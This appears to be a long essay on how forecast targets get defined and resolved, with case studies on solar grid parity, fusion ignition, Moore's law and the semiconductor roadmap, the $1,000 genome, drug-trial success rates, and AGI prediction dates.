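The IEA publishes some forecasts as well as scenarios. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), its medium-term report predicted nearly 600 GW of new solar in 2025 and about 3,600 GW between 2025 and 2030. IRENA's figure for 2025 is "more than 500 GW", but this doesn't necessarily mean that the IEA's number was too high, since agencies can count either the capacity of the panels or the smaller amount that their grid connection can carry. The IEA report also expects yearly additions to fall slightly between 2026 and 2028. Because this is a forecast and not a scenario, it will be wrong if additions keep rising.

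### Grid parity

Solar power reaches grid parity when it costs no more than electricity from the grid. Forecasters have often treated this as the point at which solar no longer needs subsidies, but the cost of solar and the cost of grid electricity are both ambiguous.

The usual measure for the solar side is the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building a plant over the electricity it produces:

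> levelised cost = (investment × recovery rate + yearly running costs) / yearly output

The recovery rate is the share of the investment that the owner must pay investors each year, including interest. Suppose a solar farm costs $900 per kilowatt to build and $9 a year to run, and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At a recovery rate of 6%, its electricity costs $42 per MWh. At 12%, which is well within the range Baumgärtner and Farmer report across countries, it costs $78. Differences in interest rates could therefore let solar reach parity in one country but not in its neighbour, even if both buy the same panels and get the same sunshine.

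A household compares solar with its electricity bill, which includes taxes and the cost of power lines. A company choosing what to build compares it with a new gas plant. If the gas plant already exists, solar has to compete with its fuel and running costs alone. In the table below, the $44 is IRENA's world average for new solar in 2025, and the $100 is its approximate figure for new gas plants in expensive markets such as Italy and Japan. Both figures come from TaiyangNews' *IRENA: Renewables Save $480 Billion in Fossil Fuel Costs In 2025*. The other prices are illustrative.

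| Solar, per MWh | Compared with, per MWh | Parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, $44 | New gas plant, $100 | Yes |
| Solar farm, $44 | Fuel and running costs of an existing gas plant, $40 | No |
| Rooftop panels, $110 | Household electricity price, $200 | Yes |
| Rooftop panels, $110 | Wholesale price at midday, $30 | No |

This ambiguity already existed when Farmer and Lafond wrote. They cite a global estimate of about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power in 2013, German plants at 9 to 16 cents, and a 2014 bid of 6 cents in Dubai. The agreed price for Hinkley Point, a planned British nuclear plant, was about 14 cents, and the US Department of Energy's target for solar was 5 cents. The Dubai bid was therefore cheaper than new nuclear power, the global estimate was more expensive, and none of the solar figures met the American target.

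A levelised cost also doesn't account for when the electricity is generated. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so the grid needs storage or other plants as well. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report for IRENA that the best sites combining renewables with storage can now supply power around the clock for less than $85 per MWh. That would be cheaper than the $100 gas plant, but the figure is for the best sites, while the $44 is an average.

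A forecast of price parity has to model the rival technology's price as well as solar's, because both can change. Farmer and Lafond give the example of a rival that costs a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and doesn't improve on average. With solar's drift of −0.10, the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about 11 years. The rival's price swings don't change that date, but larger swings make the outcome less certain both before and after it.

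IRENA tests whether a new renewable project produces electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, which is a narrower test than grid parity. In 2024, 91% of new large renewable projects met it, according to IRENA (2025). This test is much easier to check because the comparison is specified, although it doesn't include the cost of storage either.

### Fusion ignition

On 5 December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 192 laser beams at a target containing a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. The laser light heated a small cylinder around the capsule, and X-rays from the cylinder crushed the fuel until it fused. The government announced that the laboratory had achieved ignition, since the reaction had released more energy than the laser delivered. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion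 milestone* (2022) gives the figures, in megajoules (MJ):

| Energy put in | Amount | Fusion energy released | Ratio of output to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy that reached the fuel capsule | About 0.25 MJ | 3.15 MJ | More than 10 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | About 1.5 |
| Electricity drawn from the grid | About 300 MJ | 3.15 MJ | About 0.01 |

Officials compared the experiment's energy output with the energy in the laser light, and by that measure it produced about 50% more than it used. The output was only about 1% of the 300 MJ of electricity used to run the laser. A speaker at the press conference gave the 300 MJ figure and explained that the laboratory had not designed the laser to be efficient (Rev, 2022). The facility exists mainly to support nuclear weapons research, which needs extreme conditions more than cheap energy.

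The definition also came long before the result, so nobody could fairly accuse the laboratory of choosing it to suit the result. In *Celebrating NIF Ignition*, dhmunro, who designed targets for the facility, recalls that while it was being built, fusion researchers agreed that getting out more energy than the laser put in would unquestionably count as ignition. The shot also met criteria that the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, had set in 2007.

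Forecasts of when ignition would happen were much worse. The facility missed its original target of 2012 by ten years, and in 2016 the agency that funds it doubted whether the laser could ever achieve ignition. The early optimists and the later pessimists were both wrong, even though the definition of ignition hardly changed.

The definition suited the laboratory's purposes but was a poor proxy for progress towards a power station. A power station would have to produce more electricity than it consumed, and it would lose some energy converting heat into electricity. At 40% conversion, a laser that drew 300 MJ would need a fusion yield of 750 MJ per shot just to break even, about 240 times what the facility achieved. Physics Today reports that the facility's chamber can safely contain 45 MJ, or perhaps 100 MJ after modest upgrades. A question about whether this facility would ever produce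 "net energy" would therefore have resolved "yes" in 2022 if it meant more energy than the laser light delivered, but could not resolve "yes" with the present laser and chamber if it meant more than the electricity drawn from the grid.

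## Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

"Moore's law" refers to several different forecasts about computer chips: how many components a chip contains, and how small, fast and cheap those components are. For decades these measures all improved together, so people rarely had to say which one they meant. Since about 2003 they have improved at very different rates, so engineers looking at the same chips can disagree about whether Moore's law has ended.

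### What Moore forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Adding components to a chip spread the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also meant that more chips came out faulty. At any time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimized the cost per component. Moore (1965) put this number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason to expect that rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

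Moore also expected the number to reach about 1,000 in 1970. His figures are rough and don't give a constant doubling time. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years means doubling every 14 months, while going from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five means doubling every 10.

According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, Moore reported in 1975 that his projection had come true. But *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plotted the component counts of the most complex chips available, while his original projection used the counts at which components were cheapest. The new measure is much easier to check because it needs no cost data, but it probably gives higher numbers.

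Moore then split the growth since 1959 into three parts:

> 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverness) ≈ 64,000

"Cleverness" meant designs that wasted less space between components. Moore thought it could contribute only another factor of four, while chips would keep getting larger and lines finer. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, a doubling about every 21 months. He suggested that the rate might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and that chips would have several million components within ten years.

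The result depends on the type of chip. The one-megabit memory chips that appeared around 1985 had a little over two million components, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Intel's 386 processor, from the same year, had 275,000 transistors.

### One law, several results

Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* credits Carver Mead, a Caltech professor, with first calling the trend a law. Other versions followed. David House, an Intel executive, expected chip performance to double every 18 months. Intel's *Press Kit* says the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Others apply the two-year doubling to density, the number of transistors per square millimetre.

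The table compares these versions with what happened between 2003 and 2018.

| Version | Change it implies over 15 years | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip double every year | 33,000-fold rise | About 140-fold rise | False |
| Transistors per chip double every two years | 180-fold rise | About 140-fold rise | Nearly true |
| Density doubles every two years | 180-fold rise | 38-fold or 130-fold rise | Depends on the chip |
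| Speed doubles every 18 months | 1,000-fold rise | Clock speed rose less than twofold | False |
| Cost per transistor halves every two years | 180-fold fall | Disputed | Unsettled |

Nvidia's large graphics chips went from about 130 million transistors to 18.6 billion. The chips also became more than three times as large, so their density rose only 38-fold. Apple's A12 phone chip, made with a newer process, was about 130 times as dense as the 2003 Nvidia chip.

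The fastest desktop processors went from about 3 GHz to 5 GHz. House was talking about performance, which rose more than clock speed because chips gained cores, but a program that could use only one core sped up by far less than 1,000 times. Intel published figures showing that transistors were still getting cheaper, while some outside analysts estimated that their cost had stopped falling around 2012. Someone who declared Moore's law dead in 2018 was therefore right about speed, possibly right about cost, and mostly wrong about the number of transistors.

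These versions used to agree for a physical reason. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, said in a talk that from 1975 to 2003 each generation brought more and faster transistors for the same power, according to Cadence, which makes chip-design software. But very small transistors leak current even when off, which made it hard to keep lowering the voltage. After that, raising the clock speed mostly produced heat.

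Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" companies can rely on, and finds this odd given the law's actual record. The law hasn't been very stable, since its doubling period changed from one year to two after the first decade.

### A roadmap with colours

The chip industry also made forecasts with explicit dates. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, published national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined it, and the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) came out in 1999. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS in 2016.

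ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) explains that experts from chipmakers, their suppliers, government laboratories and universities set targets up to 15 years ahead and coloured each one by how ready the industry was to meet it. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, and yellow meant they knew of one but had to develop it further. Another marking covered temporary workarounds. Red meant nobody knew of a solution that factories could use, and a run of red entries became known as the "Red Brick Wall".

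A red number could mean that the experts expected the industry to reach it, perhaps late, or that they expected the industry never to reach it. The same colour could therefore stand for a probability near 100% or near zero, a wider range than that of Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". The ITRS warned readers not to treat red numbers as targets.

### How accurate the dates were

An early US roadmap, included in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), gave dates for when the smallest features on a chip would reach particular sizes. Later editions of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) reported when factories had reached similar sizes.

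| Target size | Target date | Size reached | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 350 nm | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 250 nm | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 180 nm | 2000 |
| 120 nm | 2004 | 130 nm | 2002 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 90 nm | 2004 |

The first two dates were right and the later ones were too cautious. But the same roadmap projected 16-gigabit memory chips for 2007, while by 2003 the ITRS projected only 2 gigabits for 2007. The earlier projection was based on memory chips growing to 1,000 square millimetres. By 2003, the plan was to keep production chips below 140 square millimetres.

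The recorded dates for reaching each size also changed. The 2001 edition of the ITRS dated 250 nm to 1997 and 180 nm to 1999. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) changed these dates to 1998 and 2000, using data that counted production only after customers had approved the chips. With this change, a forecast of 1999 for 180 nm would go from correct to a year too early.

The worst errors concerned speed. The 2003 targets for the fastest on-chip clocks rose from 3 GHz to 12.4 GHz in 2009 and 53 GHz in 2018. The 2018 target was about ten times too high, and a forecast of no growth would have been much closer. The targets for length varied in accuracy. For 2018, the 2003 edition gave a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 21 nm for the metal lines in logic chips. TSMC's 7 nm process, which entered production that year, had a half-pitch of 20 nm. But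 the target for gate length was 7 nm, and the transistor gates in Intel's 10 nm process were about 18 nm long. According to SemiWiki, the ITRS became more pessimistic about gate length between 2013 and 2015.

*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review posted on a discussion forum, also found that the projections for clock speed and voltage were far too optimistic until 2007. Engineers had understood the leakage problem for decades, and Robert Dennard and his co-authors had described it in 1974. Yet until 2007, the roadmap didn't include the limit on total power in its list of reasons why clock speeds couldn't keep doubling. The reviewer asked people in the industry whether the old numbers were failed predictions or ambitious targets. Only Dennard responded to this question, and he declined to say which, but remarked that betting against Moore's law "was often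 a losing game".

EDACafe (2020) is more favorable, crediting the ITRS with predicting three major changes in transistor design as early as 1998. These were real successes, but a list of correct predictions that omits the wrong ones is little evidence of overall accuracy. The 2001 edition said that one of the three, a new insulating material, might be necessary around 2005, and Intel launched chips with it in 2007.

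### A forecast that people try to meet

The ITRS described itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. A chip factory needs new machines, chemicals and software at the same time, and suppliers have to deliver early versions of their tools two or three years before production starts. A supplier that finishes years ahead of the others has nobody to sell to. Each company can use a shared date to see when the others plan to be ready.

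If the companies then meet the date, the roadmap was accurate, but that doesn't necessarily show much skill at forecasting, because many of the people who wrote it worked for those companies. The ITRS accepted that its targets were to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies used them to compare themselves with each other. Companies also tried to beat the targets to get ahead of their rivals, which may be why some of the dates in the table were too late.

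Roadmap contributors sometimes chose a number for its likely effect. In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng recounts that his working group cut its forecast of yearly growth in clock speed from 17% to 8% in 2007, and was considering 4% by 2013. Speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the group kept 8% because it felt that a forecast of zero would stall innovation that other chips needed. This was sensible for planning but produced a worse forecast than the group's own evidence supported.

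The roadmap's red warnings are hard to score when progress continues anyway. The 1999 edition warned of a wall at 100 nm that could block progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition said the industry might hit it as early as 2003. Chipmakers reached 90 nm in 2004. The warnings may have been mistaken, or they may have directed enough research to the problem to solve it.

One way to separate forecasting skill from coordination is to compare the roadmap's dates with a simple extrapolation, such as Farmer and Lafond's random walk. The industry's efforts to keep up with Moore's law affect both forecasts, so any advantage the roadmap has is more likely to come from its contributors' knowledge. Another way is to look at targets that some participants had reasons not to meet. In 2005 the ITRS gave 2012 as the date when factories would start moving from 300 mm to 450 mm silicon wafers. Larger wafers promised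 cheaper chips, but equipment makers would have had to pay for new machines that only a few customers could afford. The 2007 edition widened the date to 2012–2016, but publishing a target wasn't enough to bring about the change, and that range passed without any volume production.

### From a length to a brand name

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a "node". A name such as "250 nm" once referred roughly to a half-pitch, usually that of the metal lines in memory chips. By 2003 companies were announcing "90 nm" logic chips whose metal half-pitch was 110–120 nm. The people writing the roadmap asked about this and learned that the 90 was an average of the half-pitch and the printed length of the gate. With a half-pitch of 115 nm and the roadmap's gate length of 65 nm, the average is 90 nm.

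The semiconductor roadmap added "hp", for half-pitch, to its labels, and later dropped the word "node" because it caused so much confusion. Companies kept using the word, and the number in each new name was usually about 0.7 times the last one, regardless of how the dimensions had changed. EDACafe reports that, by the IRDS's definition, the "5 nm" generation of 2020 was at the 18 nm node.

Process names can be misleading, as with Intel's 10 nm process and TSMC's first 7 nm process. A fin is the thin ridge of silicon that carries a transistor's current.

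| | Intel 10 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fins | 34 nm | 30 nm |
| Distance between gates | 54 nm | 57 nm |
| Distance between the tightest metal lines | 36 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate distance × metal distance | 1,944 nm² | 2,280 nm² |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 101 million | About 91 million |

None of these lengths is close to 7 or 10 nm. Intel's process has the larger number in its name, but it fits more transistors into the same area.

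Which company reached 7 nm first depends on whether the milestone is defined by name or by transistor density. TSMC was first by name, in 2018. Intel had no "7" until 2021, when it renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7". If the threshold is 90 million transistors per square millimetre, Intel can claim to have been first, because it says it shipped a few 10 nm chips in late 2017. TSMC's first 7 nm process never reached 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so it would not meet a threshold set there.

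Question writers also have to specify how density is measured. Intel calculated its figure of 101 million transistors per square millimetre for a standard mix of circuits, while the TSMC figure is an outside estimate (some analysts put it nearer 97 million). Real chips are less dense. Apple's A12 had about 83 million transistors per square millimetre, and an AMD processor made with the same TSMC process had about 52 million.

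### What "in production" means

Intel's claim also depends on whether shipping a few chips counts as production. Intel had planned its 10 nm chips for about 2016. The first one that customers could identify, in spring 2018, was a cheap laptop processor with its graphics disabled. Around the same time, Intel postponed volume production to 2019 because too many of the chips were faulty. TSMC had begun volume production of its 7 nm process in April 2018, and Apple was selling phones with the A12 by September. Intel therefore wins on density if the first shipment counts, but loses to TSMC if the rule requires volume production.

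In 2003, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) defined the start of production as the point when a factory shipped more than 10,000 chips a month using production equipment, provided that a second company followed within three months. Requiring a second company guards against one firm's exaggerated announcement. But only a few firms can now make the most advanced chips, so this rule could delay recognition of a milestone that one of them has clearly reached.

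A factory can ship 10,000 chips a month without an acceptable yield, which is the share of chips that work. In an example from the 2007 edition, a wafer holds 430 chips and 70% of them work, so a factory would need about 33 wafers a month to ship 10,000 chips. If only 10% worked, it would need about 233 wafers, and each working chip would cost roughly seven times as much. A question about whether a process is commercially viable needs a threshold for yield or cost, but companies rarely publish either figure.

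Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took a long time to get from a working machine to a useful one. Lithography prints a chip's pattern with light, and EUV's much shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* notes that people had predicted the end of ordinary optical lithography since 1977, yet factories were still using it decades later. In the late 1990s, EUV's developers hoped to have it in factories by the mid-2000s. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first two experimental EUV machines in 2006, but early machines could process only a few wafers an hour because their light sources were weak.

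Under the ITRS's usual schedule, production would have followed in about two years, but it took more than twelve. Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had started making wafers with EUV, and TSMC said a year later that its EUV chips were reaching customers in high volume. A forecast that EUV would "work" by 2006 could therefore count as correct, even though predicting high-volume sales of EUV chips by 2010 would have been wrong by about nine years.

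## The $1,000 genome and drug-trial success rates

In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health invited proposals for technology that could sequence a human genome for $1,000 by 2014, according to Progress Educational Trust's *10m dollar race to sequence 100 genomes in 10 days*. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases in DNA, and one copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of them. The goal leaves open which costs count, how much of the genome the machine has to read, and how many errors it can make, even though a price sounds easier to check than the name of a "5 nm" chip, which matches none of the chip's dimensions. Depending on the answers, the $1,000 genome was achieved in 2014, was achieved in 2019, or has yet to be demonstrated.

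### What the thousand dollars buys

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the programme, has published the costs of the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. NHGRI says the figures include labour, chemicals, utilities, overheads, initial data processing and the sequencing machines, whose price it spreads over three years. They exclude quality control, new technology, computer equipment, the management of individual projects, and nearly all the analysis, such as assembling the sequence and working out what it means for a patient. NHGRI's descriptions are not fully consistent, because another of its pages lists project management and some computer equipment among the costs it collects.

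The institute doesn't measure the cost of a genome directly. It calculates it:

> cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each base. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for its older machines and 30 for most newer ones, which read shorter pieces of DNA. Between October 2007 and April 2008, while the centres were switching to the newer machines, the cost per million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold, from $7.1 million to $1.35 million.

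For much of the period, hardly anyone was sequencing the genome that the formula describes. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains that the institute extrapolated from whatever genomes the centres were sequencing, including those of chickens and honeybees. It also says that the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment", because software has to line up the short pieces against a reference genome that scientists had already paid for.

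### A company's announcement

In January 2014 the sequencing company Illumina announced the HiSeq X Ten, which it called the first system to deliver full human genomes for less than $1,000. Dark Daily breaks the cost per genome down into $797 for chemicals, $137 for depreciation of the machines and $55 to $65 for technicians, which excludes overheads such as electricity. According to The Scientist's *$1,000 Genome at Last?*, the depreciation figure spreads the price of the machines over four years. BioCentury's *Illumina introduces $1,000 human genome system* (2014) reports that the company sold the machines in sets of ten for $10 million and expected a set to sequence about 18,000 genomes a year.

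The claim fails under slightly different assumptions. If a laboratory spread the $10 million over three years, as NHGRI does, the machines would cost about $185 per genome and the total would be about $1,040. If it used the four-year rule but ran the machines at half capacity, the total would be over $1,100. NHGRI's estimate of the cost per genome for January 2014 was about $4,000.

NHGRI also warns that the price of sequencing a genome can be higher or lower than the cost. Veritas Genetics began selling genome sequencing to the public for $999 in 2016, including interpretation, but a company may sell at a loss to attract customers.

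| Definition of a $1,000 genome | When it arrived |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer's estimate, with its machines in full use | January 2014 |
| A price that the public can pay | 2016 |
| NHGRI's production costs, at 30-fold coverage | 2019 |
| An audited cost for a sequence that meets the X Prize's standards | Not demonstrated under the prize's rules |

A forecaster who in 2004 gave the $1,000 genome a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2014 would have a Brier score of 0.09 if Illumina's announcement counted and 0.49 if the resolver used NHGRI's figures. The programme's interim goal, a $100,000 genome, would have been easier to resolve. People in the field thought it achievable within five years, and NHGRI's estimate fell below $100,000 in 2009.

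The goal also didn't specify which year's dollars to use. A thousand dollars in 2004 was worth about $1,255 by 2015, and NHGRI's estimate for October 2015 was $1,245. In 2004 dollars, the institute's figures first met the goal in 2015 rather than 2019, although some later estimates were above it again.

### The prize that nobody won

The Archon Genomics X Prize offered $10 million for much better genome sequencing. Its organisers announced it in October 2006 and changed the rules five years later.

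| | 2006 rules | 2011 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 100 | 100 |
| Time allowed | 10 days | 30 days |
| Maximum cost per genome | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Maximum errors | 1 in 100,000 bases | 1 in 1,000,000 bases |
| Completeness | 98% | 98% |

In a genome of 3 billion bases, the first error limit allows 30,000 mistakes and the second allows 3,000. Teams also had to work out which of a person's two copies of each chromosome carried each variant. In *Who wants the X Prize?*, Perkel quotes Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute as saying that the original target was far beyond what anyone had done "at any price". The Harvard geneticist George Church told Perkel that the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence the first human genome, had completed only 93% of it, with about one error in 10,000 bases.

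Only eight organisations registered in the first few years. Davies (2011), in *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off*, reports that some observers blamed the ten-day limit and the rule about chromosome copies. The 2011 version gave teams more time but cut the cost limit by 90%, because ordinary machines had already met the old one. According to XPRIZE's *Outpaced by innovation*, the new $1,000 limit was to apply to the audited total cost.

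The judges could count a team's errors only by comparing its sequences with more accurate ones, and in 2011 scientists had no agreed way to validate a sequence. Alzforum's *100 Centenarian Genomes in 30 Days Could Net $10 Million* describes the organisers' plan to make their own "answer sheet" before the contest.

XPRIZE cancelled the prize in 2013, before any team had competed. Only two teams had signed up under the revised rules. In HuffPost's *Outpaced by innovation*, the foundation explained that companies could already sequence a genome for less than $5,000 in a few days, without help from the prize, and were "moving quickly towards the goals". On a later page, XPRIZE wrote that the industry had "already exceeded those benchmarks", which it listed as 30 days and one error per million bases, from the 2011 rules, and $10,000 per genome, from the 2006 rules. A cost of just under $5,000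 meets the 2006 limit but is almost five times the 2011 limit of $1,000, and neither statement mentions a test of accuracy. XPRIZE also wrote on the later page that it cancelled the contest "rather than shift the goalposts", although it had already changed the goals in 2011.

A forecaster who predicted in 2006 that somebody would win the prize was wrong. But the cancellation is weak evidence about whether anyone could have met the standard, so a question about the technology would have had to be resolved some other way or annulled.

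### A genome finished three times

Scientists have announced the completion of the human genome at least three times.

| Announcement | What they had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | A draft covering about 90% of the genome at 99.9% accuracy | About a tenth of the genome, and many smaller gaps |
| April 2003 | A "finished" sequence with fewer than one error in 100,000 bases | About 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches |
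| March 2022 | A sequence without gaps for every chromosome except the Y | The Y chromosome, which followed in 2023 |

The 2003 announcement described the sequence as covering 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes. This was a reasonable target, but it left out the repetitive stretches, which the machines of the time couldn't piece together. The 2022 team avoided another difficulty by using a cell line whose two copies of each chromosome were nearly identical. A person's own genome has about 6 billion bases across both copies, and the copies differ.

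The planners of the Human Genome Project expected it to take 15 years from 1990. It took 13, and the project is often praised for finishing early. If finishing means producing the complete sequence published in 2022, the work took about 32 years and the forecast was about 17 years too early.

The cost is just as hard to determine. NHGRI estimates that producing the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The better-known figure of $2.7 billion is what the United States spent on the whole project, including research on other species and on ethics.

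### Starting from a base rate

Forecasters predict sequencing costs, like solar panel costs, by extending a trend. When there is no trend, they can look at how often similar things have happened, which is called reference-class forecasting. The method grew out of work in the 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and ignore how similar projects turned out.

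New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then reviews the evidence. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a cancer drug entering phase 1 will be approved in the United States.

She begins by choosing a class, such as all drugs that entered phase 1. Next she finds its frequency. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a study by the industry group BIO and two data companies, covers 9,704 drug programmes and gives these rates:

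| Stage | Share that pass | Chance of approval for a drug entering this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The last column comes from multiplying the remaining pass rates, so 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 gives 7.9%.

She then starts from the study's figure for cancer drugs alone, 5.3%, which suits this case better. She should go higher if the developers will use a biomarker (a measurable sign, such as a mutation) to choose patients likely to respond. Programmes that did this had a 15.9% chance of approval, compared with 7.6% for the others, so she might double the odds, which takes her from 5.3% to about 10%. She shouldn't treat this as exact, because many of the biomarker programmes were for cancer and the two adjustments may overlap.

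She could narrow the class to drugs very similar to hers, but she would soon have few cases left. If 2 of 20 similar drugs won approval, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

### How counting changes the rate

Published estimates of the same probability differ by almost a factor of two.

| Source | Period covered | Chance of approval from phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
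| Hay and colleagues (2014) | 2003–2011 | 10.4%, or 15.3% for each drug's lead disease |
| Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) | 2000–2015 | 13.8% |
| BIO study (2021) | 2011–2020 | 7.9% |
| IQVIA, a health-data company (2024) | 2023 | 10.8% |

Drug-trial success rates depend partly on what researchers count as a case. If a company tests a drug against four cancers and wins approval for one, the success rate is 100% when each drug is a case, but 25% when each pairing of drug and disease is. In Hay and colleagues' study, the rate rises by about half when they count only the disease that the developer is pursuing most actively for each drug.

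Success rates also depend on how researchers handle missing records. Wong, Siah and Lo, in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used data on more than 21,000 compounds and followed each drug through its trials for each disease. If a drug appeared in phase 1 and phase 3 but not in phase 2, they assumed that it had passed phase 2. Ignoring such cases would have removed successes from the count and lowered the rate. They also had to count a programme as a failure after a long enough period without news, because companies often drop drugs without announcing it. If that period is too short, researchers count slow programmes as failures.

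IQVIA calculates its success rate for a year by multiplying that year's pass rates for all the phases, but no drug went through every phase in 2023. The rate can therefore jump from one year to the next even if no group of drugs did better from start to finish.

Drug-trial success rates vary widely by disease. In Wong, Siah and Lo's data, 3.4% of cancer programmes succeeded, compared with 33.4% of programmes for infectious-disease vaccines. The overall rate therefore depends on the share of programmes that target cancer. Rates also change over time. In the same study, the cancer rate fell to 1.7% in 2012 and rose to 8.3% by 2015, so a ten-year average used for a forecast in 2015 may already have been out of date.

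### Experts against the base rate

Evidence so far suggests that experts struggle to beat the base rate, even when they know a lot about a particular trial. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that each of five trials in their own field would meet its main goal. Their average forecast of 34% was close to the actual success rate of 40%, but they were much worse at telling which trials would succeed.

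| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Cancer specialists | 0.29 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Rule based on past success rates | 0.19 |

The 137 specialists did better than random guessing but worse than someone who said 50% every time. This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasters might suggest, because they all forecast the same few trials, and a couple of surprising results could have hurt nearly everyone's score.

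In a second study from the same research group, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), 740 lead researchers gave forecasts for their own trials soon after registering them. They scored 0.25 on average for the main result, no better than always saying 50%, and a much worse 0.52 for whether the trial would finish on time. They tended to give higher probabilities to trials that later succeeded, but their probabilities were too high overall. A forecaster could probably do better by starting from the base rate and adjusting it slightly based on the researchers' confidence.

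### Endpoints fixed in advance

Researchers can run studies like these because drug trials already have most of what a checkable forecast needs. The sponsor registers the trial's main outcome, called the primary endpoint, and when it will be measured, usually in a public database and before the first patients enrol. If the results are good enough, the company applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which works to a target date for its decision. Thousands of trials follow roughly the same procedure, so forecasters can build a track record.

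Registration matters because a trial measures many things. If a useless drug has ten independent endpoints, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, after the funder began requiring researchers to register their trials. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of existing treatments, but the size of the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing their primary outcomes late.

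Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it lets others notice. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. Only nine had reported every outcome as planned. Reports of the other 58 left out a total of 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing that they were new.

Some endpoint changes are justified. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers testing the drug remdesivir planned to compare patients' condition on day 15, but they switched to time until recovery when it became clear that the illness could last longer than expected. The statisticians who proposed the change didn't know which patients had received the drug, so they couldn't have picked the endpoint that made it look best. A forecasting question about the original endpoint would still have needed a rule for handling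 the change. The simplest rule is to score the question on the endpoint registered when it opened, and annul it if the researchers don't report that endpoint.

Regulators can also make unexpected decisions. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later data favoured the drug in one trial but not the other. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, but the agency approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, which the agency treated as a proxy for helping patients. A forecast of approval was therefore correct, even if the forecaster had expected the drug to help patients and it didn't.

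### Which class does AGI belong to?

Drug-trial success rates can be calculated from 9,704 drug programmes, but too few attempts to build AGI have succeeded or failed to give a similar rate. One substitute is the record of past predictions. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade.

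The record of failed AGI predictions should make people suspicious of anyone who says "about 20 years", but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. AGI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive by then was wrong. That would be true whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. The record is better evidence of how people choose dates than of when AGI will arrive.

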